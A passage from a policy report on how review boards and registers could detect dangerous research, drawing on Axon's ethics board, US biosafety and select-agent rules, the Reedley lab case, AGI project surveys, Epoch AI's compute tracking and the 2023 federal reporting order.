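Authors in the other 83% did not necessarily ignore good advice, since a flag can be mistaken and usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers raised the concern. The search would also have missed researchers who abandoned a project because of a flag. But the timing of the review probably matters, because authors have normally collected their data and run most of their experiments before they submit a paper to a conference.

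Nishi and colleagues suggest that conferences require a short, early ethics submission before researchers can submit the full paper. They also want authors to disclose earlier flags confidentially when they submit the work elsewhere. The early submission would be more useful to a board trying to identify dangerous projects because it would reveal work still under way, but it would miss work that nobody intended to publish at a conference.

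### Axon's board and the Taser drone

Axon makes body cameras and the Taser, an electric-shock weapon that 94% of American police agencies issue. It created an ethics board of outside experts to advise it on AI products, and the board had some early influence. According to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), Axon kept facial recognition out of its products and withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media.

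In 2021 Axon told the board that it was planning a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes how the board spent more than a year on the idea and narrowed it to a small trial, in which police would use the drone only where approaching an armed person would put an officer in danger. The board drew up a long list of safeguards, including a lock that would prevent the weapon from firing until a supervisor approved. It then voted 8–4 against the trial, even with every safeguard in place. The majority doubted that police agencies would enforce the rules.

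Less than three weeks later, on 2 June 2022, Axon announced that it had begun developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings, and proposed using them in schools. It had told the board only shortly beforehand. The members had never evaluated using the drones in schools, and they had not yet explained their vote on the police trial to the company. They urged Axon to wait. In The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Barry Friedman, the board's chair, said that the operating principles had required the company to consult the board first.

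Nine of the twelve members resigned. (Some accounts say nine of eleven, but the members' report gives twelve, which fits the 8–4 vote.) Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, defended the announcement as a contribution to public debate about school safety, according to PBS's *Company halts plans for Taser drone*. Axon still paused the project. By January 2023 Smith was again trying to build public support for armed drones, and Axon later bought a company that makes military ones.

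The board knew about the original project because Axon had described it to them. Axon then changed the plan and broke its promise to consult the board, which could not penalise it for doing so. A board like this learns only what its institution is required to tell it. The members could put pressure on Axon mainly by resigning publicly, which they could do only once.

All nine had also signed agreements not to reveal unreleased products, so their report discusses only what Axon had already made public. If members of a similar board learned of a dangerous AI project that the company was keeping secret, they might have to break a contract to warn the government.

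Even the board's clearest success did not last. In December 2025 Axon began testing facial recognition on police body cameras in Edmonton, Canada. According to Ada Derana's *AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada*, Friedman objected that there had been too little public debate and expert vetting. Smith replied that the trial was not a product launch. Axon now has an Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which provides "ongoing input and feedback", according to Axon's *Connected for Safety* (2026).

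### Giving a company board more to see

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the design of a company board into five questions, about its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decisions and resources. A board's structure strongly affects what it can find out. A board of employees usually gets information more easily, because its members know their colleagues and understand how the company works. But managers can disband it, and its members may suffer for opposing a profitable project. An external board is more independent but may take longer to learn what is going on.

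Some arrangements could reduce this trade-off. Board members could attend research team meetings, or the board could become a trusted contact for employees who want to report misconduct. It could also commission outside audits. Schuett and colleagues think a board should be able to call its own meetings at short notice, since one that has to wait for the company's invitation may respond too late to an emergency. Axon's board officially met only twice a year, with some contact in between.

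A contract can also make an external board's decisions binding. The worst legal consequence of disobeying would be liability for breach of contract, so the board still could not physically stop a project. When Schuett and colleagues wrote, they knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram. They expect many AI companies to resist giving a board so much control.

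A narrower contract might be enough to reveal dangerous projects. A company could promise to tell the board about every large training run before starting it and every new use of a product before announcing it, and to pay a penalty for each omission. This would have addressed the failure at Axon more directly than binding votes, because the board never had a chance to vote on the plan for schools. The board would still need a way to notice omissions, such as access to the company's computing records.

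### Delay, rigid rules and evasion

Jordan concedes that review committees can become slow and bureaucratic, restrict researchers' freedom, and make their grants slower and more expensive. The ICLR conference received 47,893 papers between 2021 and 2026, about 8,000 a year, which gives a rough idea of the possible workload. If each paper had been a separate project that needed two readers, as at Stanford, the committees would have had to arrange about 16,000 readings a year for this one conference. Reviewers flagged about 5% of the papers, and a federal committee that received the same share would have had about 400 cases a year. The committee on genetic research that Jordan used as a model had 15 members.

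The ESR shows that a lighter process is possible. Its applicants wrote about a page, and none of those asked wanted to write less. But nearly all the interviewees said a more burdensome process would have taken too much time for them to participate. The panel saved work by reading only the proposals the institute already wanted to fund. Stanford HAI suggests that the National Science Foundation could add one or two reviewers to its existing panels instead of creating new ones.

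A short form helps with compliance but gives the board less information, and the missing details may be those that would reveal a dangerous project. A compromise would be to ask everybody for a page and require much more from the few projects that look serious. Jordan's levels of review follow this principle, but group 2 is so broad that developers of autocorrect might have to wait for approval.

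Jordan wants clear categories partly because human-research boards with vague definitions of risk have made very different demands of similar studies. Fixed categories would make the committees more consistent, but they might not suit a new kind of system, and researchers could learn to describe their work in whatever way attracted the least review. Jordan also raises the possibility that the official responsible for a committee could face fines or jail for failing to refer a project upwards, and a cautious official might respond by referring almost everything.

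Attempts to avoid rigid rules have caused other problems on existing boards. Jordan mentions political interference, members chosen for their views, and capture by powerful interests. Capture could be a particular danger in AI, because a local committee needs members who understand the technology, and many of those people work for the developers or hope to.

Jordan also warns that committees without enough money or authority can frustrate researchers and lead some to break the rules on purpose. If a board relies on researchers to declare their own projects, the burden of review can therefore reduce the number of projects it hears about. The researchers who stop reporting may include those who expect the most trouble from the committee, and their absence would make the remaining applications look safer than the field as a whole. Partnership on AI lists resentment and a false sense of security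 among the risks of its own proposals.

Some delay may be worthwhile. The Stanford researcher who had already collected the disputed data could no longer address the panel's concerns, and many ICLR authors were probably in a similar position. An earlier review might have delayed their work by a few weeks but had a better chance of changing it. The case for delay is stronger for large projects, where a few weeks are a small part of the schedule and a mistake could do more harm.

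### Why universities are easier to reach

Bernstein and colleagues tied review to funding because this was one of the few moments when the university had leverage over AI researchers. Scientists also need to publish, and Jordan notes that if they skip human-research review, journals may refuse or retract their papers and they can face misconduct charges.

Neither pressure works on a company that pays for its own research and keeps the results secret. Jordan seems to have had mainly academics in mind. The review form asks about applicants' links with industry, and one suggested source of funding for the committees is the overhead that universities charge on research.

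Jordan (2021), in *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence Review in a Soft Law Environment*, points out that proposals for AI review boards copy the form of human-research boards without the law behind them. In the United States, human-research boards apply the Common Rule, regulations that 22 federal agencies have agreed on. Without similar regulations for AI, a university can still impose review on its own staff, but a company's board has only the authority the company gives it.

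Companies do have internal points of control. Microsoft Research has run an ethics review programme since 2013, and Bernstein and colleagues suggest that firms could make review a condition for hiring interns or permanent staff. For frontier AI, it might work better to make review a condition for getting computing time. If the board had to approve any allocation of chips to a large training run, it would learn of the project before training started. But the company would have to adopt this rule voluntarily unless a government required it.

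Congress could extend Jordan's system to companies by requiring every AI developer to register a committee. The government could easily find universities that failed to register one by comparing the register with its records of AI grants. It would have no such records for companies that paid for their own research.

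## How biological research is registered, and what the registers miss

American officials register the safety committees of institutions that take federal money for genetic research. They also register everyone who holds certain dangerous microbes and toxins, regardless of who funds the work. People who want review boards for AI often cite this system as a precedent. But a laboratory can stay out of both registers if it takes no federal money and holds none of the listed microbes or toxins. A building inspector came across such a laboratory in a small California town in 2022.

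### Asilomar and the biosafety committees

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some of them worried about what they might create. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match precautions to each experiment's estimated risk and to put off a few experiments.

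In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on these ideas. Institutions had to set up local committees, now called institutional biosafety committees. A national body, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, advised the NIH on the rules and the hardest cases, and later reviewed human gene therapy trials in public. In April 2019 the NIH ended the national committee's review of individual experiments, largely because other regulators and the local committees already covered gene therapy trials. It renamed the committee and asked it to advise on new biotechnology in general. Six months later Jordan proposed a federal committee that would review individual AI projects.

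The guidelines apply to an institution once it accepts NIH support for this type of research. They then cover all such research there, including projects with other funders, and an institution that breaks them can lose its grants. Some companies follow them voluntarily.

Scientists register their experiments with the local committee, and the institution sends the NIH a list of the committee's members. The 1,362 entries Jordan counted in 2019 were therefore committees, each of which might oversee a handful of experiments or hundreds. An official who wanted to know who was modifying a particular virus could search the government's grant records, but would have to ask the committees about work with other funding.

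### A register of dangerous materials

The Federal Select Agent Program began in 2003, under a law that Congress passed after someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run it. A select agent is a pathogen or toxin that could severely threaten public health or agriculture. eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, the online text of the CDC's regulations, has 44 entries, including Ebola viruses, smallpox and ricin. The Department of Agriculture lists others that threaten only animals or plants.

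Anyone who possesses, uses or transfers a select agent must have a certificate of registration, apart from a few exempt groups. A hospital laboratory that finds one in a patient's sample doesn't have to register if it reports the find and destroys or hands over the sample within seven days. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, 230 organisations were registered at the end of 2024, the latest year for which it has published a count. Registered organisations have to provide a lot of information.

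| When | What a registered organisation must provide |
|---|---|
| On applying | Its owners, the official responsible for compliance, the agents it will hold, the work it will do and the rooms it will use |
| Before any change | A request to amend the certificate, for example to add an agent or a new kind of work |
| Before a transfer | A request for approval; the recipient then confirms delivery within two business days |
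| On request | An inventory of every agent, with its source and location, and a record of who entered the area and when |
| After a theft, loss or release | An immediate report, followed by a form within seven days |

The FBI checks everyone who will have access. The programme had 8,902 approved people at the end of 2024 and barred 18 others that year. A certificate lasts at most three years. Inspectors can arrive without notice and copy any relevant records. They made 196 inspections in 2024, nearly one for every organisation on the register. CDC's *Enforcement of Select Agent and Toxin Regulations* lists maximum civil penalties for each violation of $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation. Criminal cases can lead to five years in prison. Officials rarely go that far. In 2024 they suspended or revoked no registrations, though they referred 14 matters to the FBI for possible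 investigation.

Control over supply probably does as much as these penalties to get laboratories to register. Officials must approve each transfer of a select agent in advance, and the recipient normally has to be registered for that particular agent. Under the U.S. Code, a supplier who knowingly sends a select agent to an unregistered customer can go to prison for up to five years. A scientist who wants to study Ebola has a practical reason to register, since no law-abiding supplier will provide the virus otherwise.

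The programme reports that work with select agents in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers since 2003, and no known illness among the public. This is a good record, but it covers only the laboratories that officials know about.

### Forgotten samples

Some organisations hold select agents without realising it. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) cites at least 100 reports since 2003 from organisations that discovered an agent they were not registered to hold. That is about five a year, and it excludes organisations that never found the material or did not report it.

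Many of the samples belonged to scientists who had left without handing them on. Some had obsolete names, so staff checking the freezer against the current list might not have recognised them. Others came from work that had ended decades before the register existed. The CDC proposed an explicit duty to report such discoveries, but its draft definition of "discovery" was still not in the regulations in August 2026.

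Keeping the list up to date also takes a lot of work. The CDC must review it at least every two years, weighing how deadly and contagious each agent is and whether doctors can treat the disease. Listing an agent can also hold back useful research. When the CDC asked in 2020 whether to remove *Brucella abortus*, a bacterium that infects cattle, 286 people supported removal, arguing that it would help scientists develop better livestock vaccines and tests. The CDC has since removed the bacterium from the list.

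### The warehouse in Reedley

Reedley is a farming town of about 25,000 people near Fresno. In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, who enforced the town's building code, noticed a garden hose sticking out of a hole in the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Investigation into the Reedley Biolab*, the workers let her in, and she found laboratory equipment, thousands of vials and about 1,000 mice. She reported it to the county and the FBI. About two months later the FBI told her it had closed its investigation because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction in the building.

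Local officials went back with a warrant in March 2023. The warehouse had 32 refrigerators and freezers, some of them failing. Some vials had disease names on them in English or Mandarin, while others had coded labels or none. A worker said the mice had been genetically engineered to catch and carry the COVID-19 virus. The companies running the site had no laboratory licence.

The CDC sent a team in May, after the local congressman intervened. From the labels, the team listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. It found no evidence of select agents, but it tested none of the vials, even though local officials offered to pay. In July, the officials clearing the building reported a freezer labelled "Ebola" with unmarked silver bags inside. Nobody could produce a photograph of the label, and the officials had destroyed the contents by the time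 the CDC replied to their email. The CDC "strongly disputes" the committee's criticism of its response, according to Newsweek.

An inspector who goes by the labels is relying on the owner's description, so the visit adds little to self-declaration. Because nobody tested the vials, we also can't know whether the laboratory was breaking the select agent rules. If the CDC's list was complete, the operator had no duty to register with the programme, since nothing on the list was a select agent. If the freezer did contain Ebola virus, the operator had a duty to register and had not done so.

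The purpose of the pathogens remains unclear. The House committee thought that, apart from the possible Ebola, they did not fit a bioweapons programme, but most of them did not match the medical tests that the company sold either. In March 2026 the Los Angeles Times' *She uncovered a terrifying lab hidden in California* (2026) reported that prosecutors had not charged the operator, Jia Bei Zhu, with running an illicit laboratory, and that his lawyer denied he had run one. In May a jury convicted Zhu of fraud for selling $3.8 million worth of Chinese COVID tests as American ones, and of lying to officials about his identity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reedley biolab operator convicted* (2026). In October a court postponed his sentencing again, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026). The case is good evidence that a large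 store of pathogens can escape official notice, but weaker evidence about secret research.

Reedley was one of three sites. KTNV's *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty* describes how a customer's lawsuit led to a court-ordered inspection of Zhu's earlier premises in Fresno, where inspectors found pathogens in juice and soda containers. In early 2026 investigators searched a house in Las Vegas that belonged to a company registered under one of Zhu's aliases, after a tip from someone who had worked there. A building inspector had exposed the Reedley site, so neither federal register helped to expose any of the three.

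### Laboratories that take no public money

The House committee concluded that nobody knows how many other such laboratories exist, because the United States has no system for monitoring them. It quoted a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the government does not oversee privately funded research on pathogens that are not select agents, even if the research could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. A member of the House repeated the warning after the Las Vegas search, according to the Congressional Record.

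Zhu's companies had bought some of their pathogens from respected American laboratories. The committee pointed out that Americans must show photo identification to buy cold medicines that contain pseudoephedrine, an ingredient of methamphetamine, but not to buy most pathogens. It wanted similar checks on pathogens and on the equipment for altering them. Zhu was living under a false name, so an identity check might not have exposed him. But the supplier would have had a record of what it sold and where it sent it, which could have led an inspector to the building.

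In May 2025, President Trump's executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* gave officials 180 days to produce a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous gain-of-function research that has no federal funding. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Earlier policies did not cover research without federal funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

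The government's July 2026 policy still works mainly through federal funding. It bars federal money for seven kinds of dangerous research and sends borderline projects to an independent review body. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that institutions with federal life-science funding must check all their biological research for these dangers and monitor some of the work that others fund. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. This does little to deter a company that has never wanted a grant. The government plans to deal with privately funded research through a new law, which Congress would have to pass, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site.

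The new policy also relies less on lists. Earlier rules applied mainly to named pathogens, but this one can apply to any biological agent if the research has a substantial risk of producing certain harmful results. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who welcomes the change, argues in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that no set of lists could cover everything biologists might do.

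Other scientists worry about the policy's vague wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, said in an article republished by 虎嗅网 that the policy could be either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it would discourage all research on infectious disease. About half of the 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. A board for AI would also have to choose between a list and a broad test.

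### Could chips be the listed agent?

A list works for Ebola because the virus exists before the experiment, so officials can name it, test for it and control who supplies it. An AI model does not exist until somebody trains it, and even its developers often learn what it can do only by testing it afterwards. A list of dangerous models would therefore always come too late to stop the first laboratory from making one. Officials could still require anyone with a copy to register, but a model is a computer file, which people can copy quickly and store without laboratory equipment.

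The select agent list includes some viruses that exist only if scientists make them, such as reconstructed forms of the 1918 influenza virus and hybrids of two coronaviruses. Regulators could describe these in advance because they knew which genes would make them dangerous. They cannot yet tell from a training plan whether an AI system will be dangerous.

Advanced chips are a better candidate, since they are physical objects with few manufacturers. They are easier to control than pathogens in one way, because a laboratory can grow a large stock of virus from a single vial but cannot grow chips. Officials could borrow the select agent rules on transfers and require registered sellers and buyers, approval before each sale and confirmation of delivery. Developers would then have to identify themselves to get chips, as Ebola researchers must to get the virus.

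However, owning chips is much weaker evidence of someone's intentions than holding a dangerous pathogen. Few people have a reason to keep Ebola virus, but the chips that could train a dangerous model are also used to run chatbots, forecast the weather and train harmless models. A board could use a register of chips to find where someone could train a dangerous model, but it would still have to find out what the owners were doing. Many developers also rent their computing, so the register might name the owner of a data centre rather than the developer. The Select Agent Program deals with a similar problem by approving every person with access to an agent, as well as the organisation that holds it. The equivalent for chips would be to check every customer who rents a large number of them.

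The rules on toxins show how a register could leave out small users. A scientist can hold up to 1,000 milligrams of ricin, or 1 milligram of botulinum toxin, without registering. The limit covers all of the toxin under that scientist's control, even if it is split between rooms. Suppliers of these exempt amounts must still record who receives the toxin and why they need it, and must report anything suspicious.

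Suppose a chip register exempted developers that controlled fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (an invented limit). At half their peak speed, 1,000 chips perform about 4.9 × 10^17 operations a second. They would take about 234 days to reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations, and more than six years to reach New York's 10^26. A developer below the limit could not easily train a very large model, but it could do a lot of the smaller experimental work that worried the early authors.

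The chip limit would also need frequent revision. The CDC sets its limits by estimating how much of a toxin an attacker would need, an amount that changes slowly. It recently raised the limit for one group of snail toxins from 100 to 200 milligrams after comparing them with other toxins on the list. A chip limit would have to fall as training methods improved to keep covering the same models. As it fell, more ordinary businesses would have to register, and officials might no longer manage nearly one inspection a year for each.

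A chip register could also have the weakness that the Reedley case exposed in the pathogen list. Zhu's companies could buy unlisted pathogens without registering, and a developer could likewise buy large numbers of chips just below the official specification. Officials could make this harder by basing the limit on total computing power, so that a warehouse full of older chips would also count.

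## Counting AGI projects from public information

Anyone can draw up a list of AI projects from public sources, whereas registers of pathogens or chips need a law. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, has drawn up such a list twice. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 active projects to build AGI. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72, with a presence in 37 countries. Both times the researchers wanted to find every AGI project in the world, but they could not make anyone answer their questions.

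### The search and its rules

According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Baum compiled the first survey from 11 technical surveys of the field, eight years of its journal, seven years of its conference papers, two online lists of projects, and searches of Google and Google Scholar. The 2020 team updated this work and also used the company database Crunchbase, the code-sharing site GitHub, and suggestions from readers of the first survey.

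To be included, a project had to be working towards AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence, and to have shown at least one sign of activity in the previous three years, such as a paper or a blog post. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out projects in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, unless those projects explicitly aimed to build AGI. They explain that there were too many deep-learning projects to examine one by one, and that including them all would have dominated the results.

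The team excluded 39 projects from the list because they claimed a focus on AGI but showed little work on it. These included a program that plays checkers and a code library for handling dates and times.

For each project on the main list, the team recorded seven attributes.

| Attribute | What the team found for the 72 projects in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Institution | 39 in private companies, 15 in universities, 6 in companies with public shares, 6 in nonprofits, 3 in government, 7 with no institution (four projects count twice) |
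| Lead country | 32 in the United States, 5 in China, 4 in the United Kingdom, 29 elsewhere, 2 unknown |
| Stated goals | 38 to benefit humanity, 26 to advance knowledge, 3 to make a profit; 18 stated no clear goal (some stated several, and a few had other goals) |
| Engagement with safety | 18 doing some work on it, 12 acknowledging the issue, 4 dismissing it, 38 with no position that the team could find |
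| Military links | 9 with links, 2 without, 61 unknown |
| Openness | 33 with code online, 5 with code on request, 34 with neither |
| Size | 30 with about five staff or fewer, 38 of intermediate size, 4 with about 50 or more |

Some of these results mainly show what projects choose to say in public. Companies ran 45 of the projects, but only three of all the projects listed profit as a goal. The team counted Cyc, an American project dating from 1984, as active on safety because a partner promised on its website that the software would explain its conclusions. Most of the nine military links involved funding for basic research, and the team found no sign of a military pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes. But the team could not settle the question for 61 projects, and it acknowledged that a serious military programme would probably be secret.

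Baum cited the large number of academic projects in 2017 as a reason to set up review boards at universities. By 2020 that number had fallen from 21 to 15, mostly because project leaders had retired or moved on, while the number at private companies had risen from 32 to 39. Fitzgerald and colleagues still saw a role for university boards, but a smaller one.

### How many projects the first survey missed

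Most of the rise from 45 projects to 72 came from better searching. The 2020 team also looked for projects that had been running in 2017 and found 25 that Baum had missed. That brought the 2017 total to at least 70, so the field had barely grown in three years. Crunchbase and GitHub together supplied 25 of the 39 new names on the 2020 list.

Baum had therefore found at most 45 of 70 projects, or 64%. By the 2020 team's size categories, these included 20 of the 21 projects with roughly 15 or more staff, but only 25 of the 49 smaller ones. A search like this could work fairly well for a board concerned only with big, public organisations, but it would miss about half of the small teams, even counting only those that later came to light.

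Six of the missing projects could not have been on the first list because they had no public presence in 2017. They later launched websites that gave earlier starting dates. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest that about six more projects might have been invisible in the same way in 2020. This estimate covers only projects that eventually announce themselves.

Both counts are lower bounds for other reasons too. The researchers searched mainly in English, so they may have missed projects in China, Russia or Japan. They did not try to trace everyone building on the open-source code. They also had to judge what qualified as AGI research, and warn that others might read the same evidence differently.

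A review board could better estimate how many projects it was missing with a method ecologists use to count fish. Two teams would search without sharing their lists. Suppose one found 50 projects, the other found 60, and 30 appeared on both lists. The second team would have found 30 of the first team's 50, or 60%. If it had found the same share of all projects, the total would be 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100. The institute's surveys can't be used this way, because the 2020 team started from Baum's list. The method also underestimates the total when the same projects are hard for both teams to find, as secret ones would be.

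### What happened to the projects on the list

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now have the strongest publicly available models. The surveys were mixed in how they treated these companies and some other large developers.

| Organisation | Treatment in the 2017 and 2020 surveys |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | On both lists, among the largest projects |
| DeepMind, owned by Google | On both lists, among the largest projects |
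| Google Brain, a separate Google laboratory | Left off both lists |
| Anthropic | On neither list, since it did not exist until 2021 |
| Microsoft | One research group on both lists |
| Facebook, now Meta | One project, CommAI, on both lists |
| Alibaba | Left off both lists |

OpenAI and DeepMind said openly that they wanted to build general AI, so a search for stated aims found them years before they had widely known products. Google Brain did not describe itself that way. Fitzgerald and colleagues knew it had done some AGI work with DeepMind, but left it out of their count because it focused on narrow AI. Some of its researchers had helped invent the transformer in 2017. Google merged the lab with DeepMind in 2023, and the combined organisation develops the Gemini models.

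The team also searched carefully for AGI projects at Alibaba, Amazon, Apple and four other large technology companies, and found none. It noted Apple's reputation for secrecy and acknowledged that it might have missed a project there. Alibaba has since become one of China's leading developers of language models. It already had the money and engineers in 2020, but a board looking for stated aims would have had no reason to visit it.

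No list of projects could have included Anthropic when the team collected its data, mainly between June and September 2020, because most of the company's founders were still working at OpenAI. Many of the founders would have appeared on a list of OpenAI's senior researchers, so a board that tracked people as well as organisations might have noticed their departure.

Identifying projects by their stated aims also produced many names that turned out not to matter much. The 2020 list included Kimera and NARS alongside OpenAI. Kimera, a small company in Oregon, announced a product named Nigel in 2016 as "the first commercially deployable artificial general intelligence technology", but others described it as a personal assistant similar to Siri. The leader of NARS, a project at Temple University, suggested in 2011 that it might reach human-level AI by 2021.

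The other attributes would not have helped much to identify the future leaders. OpenAI and DeepMind both said they wanted to benefit humanity, and the team rated both as active on safety, so a board that ranked projects by their public attitudes might have put them among the least worrying. Size was a better guide, since OpenAI and DeepMind were two of the four largest projects in 2020. The other two, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were Swiss-based brain simulation projects, and neither produced a leading AI system.

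Fitzgerald and colleagues recognised the main weakness in their approach. They wrote that the field would look substantially different if AGI could come from deep learning, and called for more research on that possibility. They began collecting data within weeks of OpenAI publishing GPT-3, a deep-learning system. A review board can still treat a stated ambition to build AGI as a useful sign, but the lack of one is little evidence that a large company training powerful models isn't developing a dangerous system.

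### A permanent observatory

The institute's surveys were one-off efforts, three years apart. Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023), in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, proposed a permanent body to collect facts about AI for governments. They modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments, though the observatory would have to work much faster. It would have six tasks:

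- keep a standard database of incidents involving AI
- maintain a register of the most important AI systems
- gather data on spending, locations and uses
- study the effects of AI on areas such as jobs, education and health
- offer governments model laws
- publish an annual report, with forecasts for the next two or three years

The register would be the most useful part for a review board. Mulgan and colleagues would choose systems by the number of people affected, the hours people spend with them, and the stakes. The first two criteria favour popular products. If a company trained a very capable model and used it only for its own research, the model would have few users and no public incidents. It might still qualify because of the stakes, but the observatory would first have to hear about it.

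The observatory could help with that by adopting something like the American government's payments to employees who report wrongdoing and, ideally, by setting rules for outside access to models. But under the proposal, governments would keep the power to make rules, so the observatory could not compel a company to register. Mulgan and colleagues expect both the main governments and the large companies to be hard to win over, and they concede that much of the most important work in AI is deliberately secret.

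Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, made a similar case in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*. He wanted an international body to ask which models exist, what they can do and what risks they pose. Even someone who had helped to run a leading laboratory thought governments still needed to find out which models exist.

### Tracking models instead of aims

Epoch AI already does some of the observatory's work. Its public database covered more than 3,700 models in November 2026. Epoch AI lists trained models regardless of their developers' stated goals, so the database can include the deep-learning systems that the AGI surveys left out.

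One part of the database covers models trained with more than 10^23 operations, which typically costs at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. Our World in Data's *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* (2026) charts these models by field, with data up to 7 March 2026. In mid-2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributed over half of the known large models to American developers and a quarter to Chinese ones. Developers in the European Union had produced 45 of them and those in the United Kingdom 41.

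Besides its estimates of chip ownership and computing use, Epoch AI collects figures on developers' revenue, funding and staff. It reports that by July 2026 it had data on more than 500 large computing clusters and was tracking data centre construction through permits and satellite images. A board could use this data to learn some of the facts it needs, such as a developer's computing power and the location of its machines. The board could not learn from the data what a developer planned to train next, though a new data centre would give some warning of a larger model.

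Epoch AI searched for models above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations in three places: recent releases from leading laboratories, the top of public performance rankings, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It reviewed every recent release from seven developers that it knew had enough chips. The final list included five models from Anthropic, which was not one of the seven, and this suggests that the wider search was worth doing.

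When Epoch AI has to work backwards from a language model's test scores, it follows four steps:

1. Collect the model's scores on several tests, along with the scores of models whose training compute is known.
2. For each test, fit an S-shaped curve relating training compute to the score.
3. Read off the amount of compute that matches the model's score on each test.
4. Take the median of these amounts.

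Epoch AI tested the method on Qwen-2.5 72B, an Alibaba model that took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train. The estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold, while the true figure is below it. The method also doesn't suit reasoning models, which do extra computing when answering and so may score higher than their training compute would suggest. For these, Epoch AI relied on clues such as the developer's supply of chips and the abilities of its earlier models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it started from Anthropic's comment that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and estimated 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 operations.

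By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it believed were above the threshold. It classed nine of the estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had developed 19 of the 33 models, including all ten with speculative estimates but none of those with high-precision estimates. Epoch AI found another 22 models that were probably below the threshold but might have been above it.

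In November 2026 the page still listed the same 33 models, so it omitted everything released since mid-2025. Keeping such a list up to date is probably getting harder. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* noted that many developers, including Anthropic for Claude 3, had not published enough information to work out their models' training compute. The AI Index (2026), an annual report from Stanford University, found that frontier laboratories were disclosing less, and that independent tests did not always confirm what developers reported.

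All three of Epoch AI's searches also depend on developers releasing, or at least announcing, their models. A model that a company kept for its own use would not appear in a ranking or on a download site, even if outsiders knew roughly how many chips the company had.

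## The US federal reporting rule of 2023–2025 and the bills of 2026

A government can order developers to disclose the facts that outsiders such as Epoch AI have to estimate. The United States tried this under an executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. Members of Congress have since drafted three bills on frontier AI, and at least one would create a public register of developers.

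### What the order required

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 appears in the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to begin demanding reports from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown an intent to. These companies had to report:

- any training under way or planned, and how they were protecting it from intruders
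- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they were guarding them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, and what the company had done in response

Until the government wrote guidance on testing, companies had to report any tests of whether the model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself.

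Any individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report it, along with its location and total computing power, whether or not they meant to train a model. A cluster is a set of machines wired together to work on one job.

The order defined a dual-use foundation model partly by what it could do. The model had to be general-purpose, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and either perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. A developer can't be sure before training whether a model will meet the last condition, so the order also set interim thresholds, which Commerce could revise.

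| Subject of the report | Interim threshold | Training time on a cluster at the threshold, at 40% of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| General model | More than 10^26 operations | About 29 days |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations | About 42 minutes |
| Cluster in a single data centre | 10^20 operations a second, with connections faster than 100 gigabits a second | Not applicable |

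### Finding the machines before the model

At full speed, a cluster at the reporting threshold needs 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the threshold for a general model. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, it needs 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days. Anyone with a reportable cluster could therefore train a reportable model within about a month. The cluster rule could also identify a developer before the model rule did, because a company that had no firm plans to train such a model, or was hiding them, would still have had to declare its cluster.

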